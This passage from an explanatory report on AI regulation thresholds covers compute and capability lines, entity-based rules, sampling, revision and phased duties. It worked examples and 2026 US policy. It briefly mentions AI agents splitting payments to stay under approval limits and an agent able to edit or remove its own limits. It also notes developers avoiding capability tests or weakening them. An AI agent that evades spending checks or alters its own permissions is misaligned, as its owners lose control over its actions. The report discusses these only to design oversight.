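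Clauses about purpose require evidence of intent, and the merger clause has not stopped companies from adjusting deals to stay below the notification threshold. Clauses about effects are easier to enforce. They also suit AI agents better, because a program that splits a $950 order has no motive for a court to examine. Either kind can cast suspicion on people with innocent reasons, as the law on structuring cash deposits did.

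Aggregation fails when the parts share neither a controller nor a purpose. In the chain of independent companies that each modified the previous one's model, only the model connects B, C and D. Officials could require anyone who publishes a model to state the training compute behind it, and anyone who modifies it to add their own. D would then have a total to check, provided everyone before it had reported honestly.

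### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying the threshold to companies instead. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties then apply to the company's activities as a whole.

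Under this approach, whether the duties apply does not depend on whether an update is a new model or whether synthetic data counts as training. A developer that runs hundreds of small models together is not exempt just because each one is small. The duties can also cover dangers that don't come from any model's properties, such as a foreign government stealing a powerful algorithm or an insider sabotaging safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the threshold to need fewer revisions, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

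A covered company might report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and also whenever it made a major decision likely to increase its systems' abilities substantially, whether or not it called the result a new model. Anthropic's scheduled Risk Reports already work somewhat like this.

The obvious way to evade such a rule is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already deal with this. Courts can hold owners responsible when they abuse a company's separate legal status, labour law can treat connected businesses as one employer, and banking rules take common control into account. They also expect evasion to be easy to notice, because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

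That works well against splitting but less well against repricing, because accountants still have to decide what counts as spending on AI development. Suppose a company buys $2 billion of chips, uses them for development 40% of the time and spreads the cost over five years. Its spending this year could be counted as $2 billion, $800 million or $160 million, depending on the method.

A more serious objection is that small companies may build dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risks. The protein model ESM3, which was trained with a tenth of the compute set by the EU's threshold, shows that a developer doesn't need a billion-dollar budget to raise concern.

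They also describe a hybrid, which uses a model's compute to decide which companies to regulate and then applies duties to those companies' wider activities. California's SB 53, which became law later in 2025, resembles this.

### Combining two measures

A second measure can catch what the first one misses, or spare cases that the first one wrongly includes, but it can't do both at once. Suppose each of two triggers misses 20% of risky models and flags 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If either trigger is enough to impose the duty, a risky model escapes only when both miss it:

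0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

A harmless model avoids the duty only if neither trigger flags it, so 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of harmless models are flagged. If the duty applies only when both triggers flag a model, it misses 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of risky models and covers 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmless ones. The table applies these rates to 10 risky models and 90 harmless ones.

| Trigger | Risky models missed | Harmless models flagged | Expected catch out of 10 risky | Expected false alarms out of 90 harmless |
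|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alone | 20% | 10% | 8 | 9 |
| Either | 4% | 19% | 9.6 | 17.1 |
| Both | 36% | 1% | 6.4 | 0.9 |

Moving from a single trigger to an "either" rule catches 1.6 more risky models but raises 8.1 more false alarms, or about five for each extra catch. That trade-off is worthwhile if flagged models must undergo a day of testing, but not if they are banned.

In practice, different measures tend to misclassify the same models. A small, efficient model from a new company may fall below thresholds for compute, revenue and number of users. Suppose two triggers each miss 20% of risky models, and oversight applies when either one is met. This rule misses 4% of risky models if the triggers' errors are independent, but 10% if half of the risky models that one trigger misses also escape the other.

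SB 53 uses a "both" test for its heavier duties, which apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million. If revenue were as good a guide to danger as compute, the test would miss 36% of risky models. But California uses revenue to spare companies that can't afford the duties, so it may be a worse guide than compute. The revenue condition probably excludes few risky models at present, because the leading developers are far above both lines, but it would exclude more if start-ups trained frontier models before they earned much.

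Rules that apply only when both thresholds are met are also easier to avoid, because staying below one is enough. Nvidia did this with the A800 by reducing only the chip's connection speed.

The EU's system is closer to "either", because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. But designation isn't automatic. If officials examine a share *r* of the models below the threshold, and their examination is as accurate as the second trigger in the example, the share of risky models missed is

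0.2 × (1 − 0.8*r*).

This is 4% if they examine every model, 16% if they examine a quarter, and still 20% if they examine none. The Commission has not announced any designations, so the benefit of its "either" test remains mostly theoretical.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends a two-stage system in which compute determines which models developers must test, and the results determine which are restricted. This is a "both" test, because a model is restricted only if both stages flag it. With the error rates above, it would leave 36% of risky models unrestricted, so the compute filter should flag models more readily than the test does. If the filter missed only 5% of risky models, the system would miss 24%, but developers would have to test many more harmless models.

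For agents, "either" means requiring a person's approval when a payment is large, the supplier is new or the action is hard to undo. This would cover destructive actions that cost nothing, which no spending cap can prevent, but each extra condition adds to approval fatigue.

### Looking below the line

Designation helps with drift and with models that a compute threshold never suited, but officials have to know about a model before they can designate it. Sampling models below the threshold would help them find candidates. They could choose some at random and others because they came close to the threshold or performed unusually well for their reported compute.

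Random checks are powerful where someone splits an activity into many parts. If a company reviews 5% of its agents' payments below the approval limit, the chance that it looks at least once at an order divided into *n* payments is

1 − 0.95^*n*.

The chance that a reviewer sees at least one of the payments is 40% if an order is split into ten and 92% if it is split into fifty, so splitting an order further makes detection more likely. The reviewer still has to recognise that the payment is part of a larger order. This advantage doesn't apply to training runs, because a developer would split one into only a few parts. If officials examined 10% of models, a developer with two would have a 19% chance of having at least one checked.

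Random samples can also show how well a threshold is working, which governments would need to know if they raised a compute threshold. But a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If officials tested 30 randomly chosen models and found none dangerous, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10% of such models were dangerous.

A developer could likewise run the full set of safety tests on a random tenth of its minor updates. The main cost of sampling is the testing itself. Transformer argues that requiring dangerous-capability tests on every new model would ruin many start-ups. Governments could avoid most of that harm by paying to test only a small sample of models.

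### Moving the line

Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training runs grow and algorithms improve. *Training Compute Thresholds*, the study for the Joint Research Centre, sets out a way to revise the EU's threshold. It starts with the number of models officials can assess properly and sets the threshold to capture roughly that many of the largest ones. The threshold also has to last until the next review. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold set for six months should allow for about a doubling.

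Suppose the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and officials want a threshold one-tenth as high. They could set it at 5 × 10^25 now, but the largest run might reach 10^27 in six months. The threshold would then need to be 10^26, which is too high today.

The study compares three ways of making revisions and warns that developers could exploit each of them.

| Method | How it works | How developers could exploit it |
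|---|---|---|
| Relative line | The line stays a fixed distance below the largest known run | Reveal or hide a very large run to move the line |
| Scheduled review | Officials consult experts and industry once or twice a year | Time projects around the review and disclose selectively |
| Ongoing assessment | A permanent expert body can change the line when needed | Disclose information when a change would hurt a competitor |

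The study leans towards ongoing assessment, because permanent staff would build expertise and could respond to a breakthrough. To reduce uncertainty for developers, it suggests publishing projected ranges for future thresholds and setting a minimum period between changes, with an exception for emergencies. If abilities spread to smaller models, it suggests using other regulatory tools first and lowering the threshold only as a last resort.

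Thresholds set relative to the largest training run keep the oversight workload steady. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, with a range of 6 to 35, while the number above a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP grows faster every year. But with a relative threshold, one company's decision can change every other company's duties. If the largest run jumped from 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, a threshold set at one-tenth of it would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, and models that had been at the frontier would no longer be covered, even though they were no safer than before.

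Averaging several runs would make the line more stable. If the five largest runs were all 5 × 10^26 and one of them grew tenfold, their geometric mean would rise by a factor of only 10^(1/5), or about 1.6, so the line would move from 5 × 10^25 to 7.9 × 10^25.

Relative lines make less sense for capability thresholds, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its rank. The test does need regular revision, though, because it may become saturated. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to plan for replacing the measure as well as updating its value. An agent's owner could make its permissions expire after three months, or whenever the model behind the agent changes. That would deal with much of the drift, but the owner would have to set the permissions again each time.

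Someone must also have the legal power to make revisions. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a common division of labour in which a legislature adopts a broad definition and an agency issues a more detailed one that it can update. California gives its agency less power. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

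### Steps instead of a notch

Phasing in duties reduces the incentive to stop just below a line. In the earlier example, crossing the line cost a developer $5 million at once and each extra 10% of scale was worth $1 million, so no developer would choose a size between 100% and 150% of the line. If the cost instead rises evenly from zero at the line to $5 million at twice the line, each extra 10% costs $0.5 million and is still worth $1 million, so no developer has a reason to shrink its project.

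Duties rarely rise that smoothly. A more realistic version has five steps of $1 million each, at 100%, 120%, 140%, 160% and 180% of the line. Developers would still shrink a project slightly above any step to fit under it, but by no more than 10% of the line, whereas the single notch could cause a reduction of 50%. The steps divide one large cluster of projects into five smaller ones, so some bunching remains.

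The EU already has two compute thresholds, at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, and the 2023 chip rule had a middle tier that only required exporters to give notice. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its capability thresholds. An agent's owner might receive a notice of purchases above $200, approve those above $500 and require a second person's approval for those above $5,000.

Some safeguards work only when complete. A developer can't protect a model from theft by securing half of the computers that hold it. Lawmakers can introduce reporting and testing gradually, but an all-or-nothing safeguard still needs a threshold, which will create a notch.

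### Forecasts and the burden of proof

A duty can take effect too late to help if it waits for proof that an activity has crossed a line. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate compute before training, and a provider above the line has to prove that its model poses no systemic risk. Estimating compute in advance would be harder for a developer that trained one model continuously, because there would be no final run to estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests that such a developer should give notice when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the line within a set period.

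A rule could also count the uncertainty in a provider's estimate against the provider. If providers had to notify whenever their estimate plus the guidelines' 30% margin reached the threshold, the published details of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which give about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been enough to require a notification. Some providers would notify unnecessarily, but they could avoid this by measuring more accurately.

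Reversing the burden of proof is even more useful for capability thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a duty triggered by dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for them. If safeguards apply unless the developer can rule out the dangerous capability, as Anthropic decided for Claude Opus 4, developers can't avoid the safeguards by not testing. But they then benefit from weak tests that make a model seem harmless, so someone else has to check how hard the testers tried to find the capability.

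Another safeguard would be to have developers predict a model's later test results from its early ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* mentions this as a way for officials to see whether a developer understands its model, and to add requirements if the developer doesn't.

Payment systems already act on forecasts. Circle, for example, counts an approval at its full amount. These forecasts are easier to trust than a developer's because the service can calculate them from the request. AP2's signed mandates also put the burden of proof on the agent.

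### Who sets the line

A developer that writes its own capability thresholds can change them whenever they become inconvenient. The advocacy group ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have retreated from safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years, and that no outside rule stopped them. ARI wants federal legislation and emphasises the retreats, but Anthropic also made several of its rules stricter. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, leading developers say they intend to explore oversight by boards or third parties, which is a much weaker commitment than giving an outsider a veto.

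Outsiders know less than developers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the public to depend on large developers for much of its knowledge of AI risks even under strong regulation. One solution is for an outside body to describe the danger and decide how much risk is acceptable, while the developer proposes the tests. The developer could tighten its thresholds at once, but would need outside approval before loosening them. Waiting for approval would also delay honest corrections to badly written thresholds.

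Legislatures and officials already set compute thresholds, though developers can still influence them through what they disclose. An agent's limits have to be put out of its reach by technical means, because an agent that can edit its own settings can change or remove them. Fireblocks' rule that two people must be involved in any change also protects owners from making hasty changes.

### Rules, standards and the American practice of 2026

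All of these designs assume that someone publishes a threshold. The alternative is a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, which leaves judges or officials to decide individual cases. In his 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that rules and standards differ in when someone works out what the law requires. Under a rule, lawmakers do most of that work before people act, while under a standard people have to predict what officials will later decide.

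Rules therefore cost more to write, and standards cost more to follow and apply. Suppose a rule costs $2 million to write and $10,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $200,000 to write and $100,000 to apply. The two cost the same when the number of cases is

($2,000,000 − $200,000) ÷ ($100,000 − $10,000) = 20.

A company whose agents make 50,000 payments a year clearly needs rules. For frontier models, a standard would be slightly cheaper in this example, because about 15 models a year come near the frontier and changes in the technology might force officials to rewrite a rule every year.

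Since June 2026, the US government has been restricting models without publishing a threshold. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

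Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, as a ban on use by foreigners. The controls took both models out of public access (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials cleared a broad release in July, according to the Center for American Progress. By August, ARI (2026) had written that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria".

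The administration finalised its voluntary framework on 1 August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group Protect Democracy sued a month later for information about the framework's contents, participants and legal basis. In October, the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models covered as unknown.

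There is a case for discretion. A developer can't design a model to fall just below a line it doesn't know, and officials can respond to a danger that nobody anticipated. The export controls on Anthropic apparently followed a report from Amazon about a way around a model's safeguards, a flaw that no compute threshold would have detected. Even the Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that the controls may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review.

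Secrecy also makes it hard for developers to comply. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action arbitrary because it came after release and did not rest on formal testing or agreed thresholds. The government was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was acting for safety reasons or retaliating. By late June, some in the industry wished for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

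Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also leaves out open models. This creates another threshold, because a developer could avoid the review by letting anyone download its model. Few leading companies would give away their best product for that reason, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

Kaplow's argument gives only limited support to this practice. A standard becomes clearer over time if officials explain their decisions, because each explanation helps developers predict later decisions. The administration has published too little for that to happen. EU officials have similar freedom to designate models below the compute line, but the law lists the criteria and lets providers ask for a reassessment.

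Critics disagree about the remedy. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the June order has much of the structure a workable system needs but should have been mandatory. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) also argues for compulsory vetting. An analysis for Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully impose a mandatory system without authority from Congress.

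### The rules compared

Some of these rules conflict. For example, a developer can't reliably forecast whether it will cross a relative threshold, because a competitor may shift that threshold during training. In the table, "tried" means that a government, developer or payment service has adopted some version of the rule, whether or not it has worked.

| Design rule | Training compute | Capability thresholds | Agent limits | Main conflict |
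|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add related parts together | Tried: EU count for each model | Proposed: add up changes across updates | Tried: period caps | Moving the line, because a long project may begin under one line and end under another |
| Regulate the company | Partly tried: SB 53 | Tried: Anthropic's regular Risk Reports | Tried: caps for a whole workspace | Looking below the line, because small companies stay out of view |
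| Use either of two measures | Partly tried: EU compute line or designation | Tried: several kinds of test | Tried: payee lists with spending caps | Phasing in duties, because each measure adds a notch |
| Let an authority reach below the line | In EU law, but no announced use | Tried: Anthropic's precautionary safeguards | Tried: AP2 sellers can send doubtful orders back | Forecasts, because developers can't plan for a discretionary duty |
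| Sample below the line | Proposed: investigate unusually capable models | No established scheme | Possible with existing payment records | Phasing in duties, because even the smallest projects may face a check |
| Revise the line or make it relative | Revision power in EU law; relative line proposed | Tried: developers revise their policies | Tried: mandates that expire | Forecasts, because the line may move during a project |
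| Phase duties in | Tried: EU lines at 10^23 and 10^25 | Tried: Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | Tried: approval and blocking at different amounts | Moving the line, because officials must update several lines |
| Act on forecasts, with a burden of rebuttal | Tried: EU notification before training | Tried: safeguards unless Anthropic can rule out the ability | Tried: Circle counts approvals in full | Relative lines, because competitors can move them |
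| Separate those who set the line from those bound by it | Tried: legislatures and officials set it | Proposed: external standards | Tried: a second person approves changes | Quick revision, because outside approval takes time |
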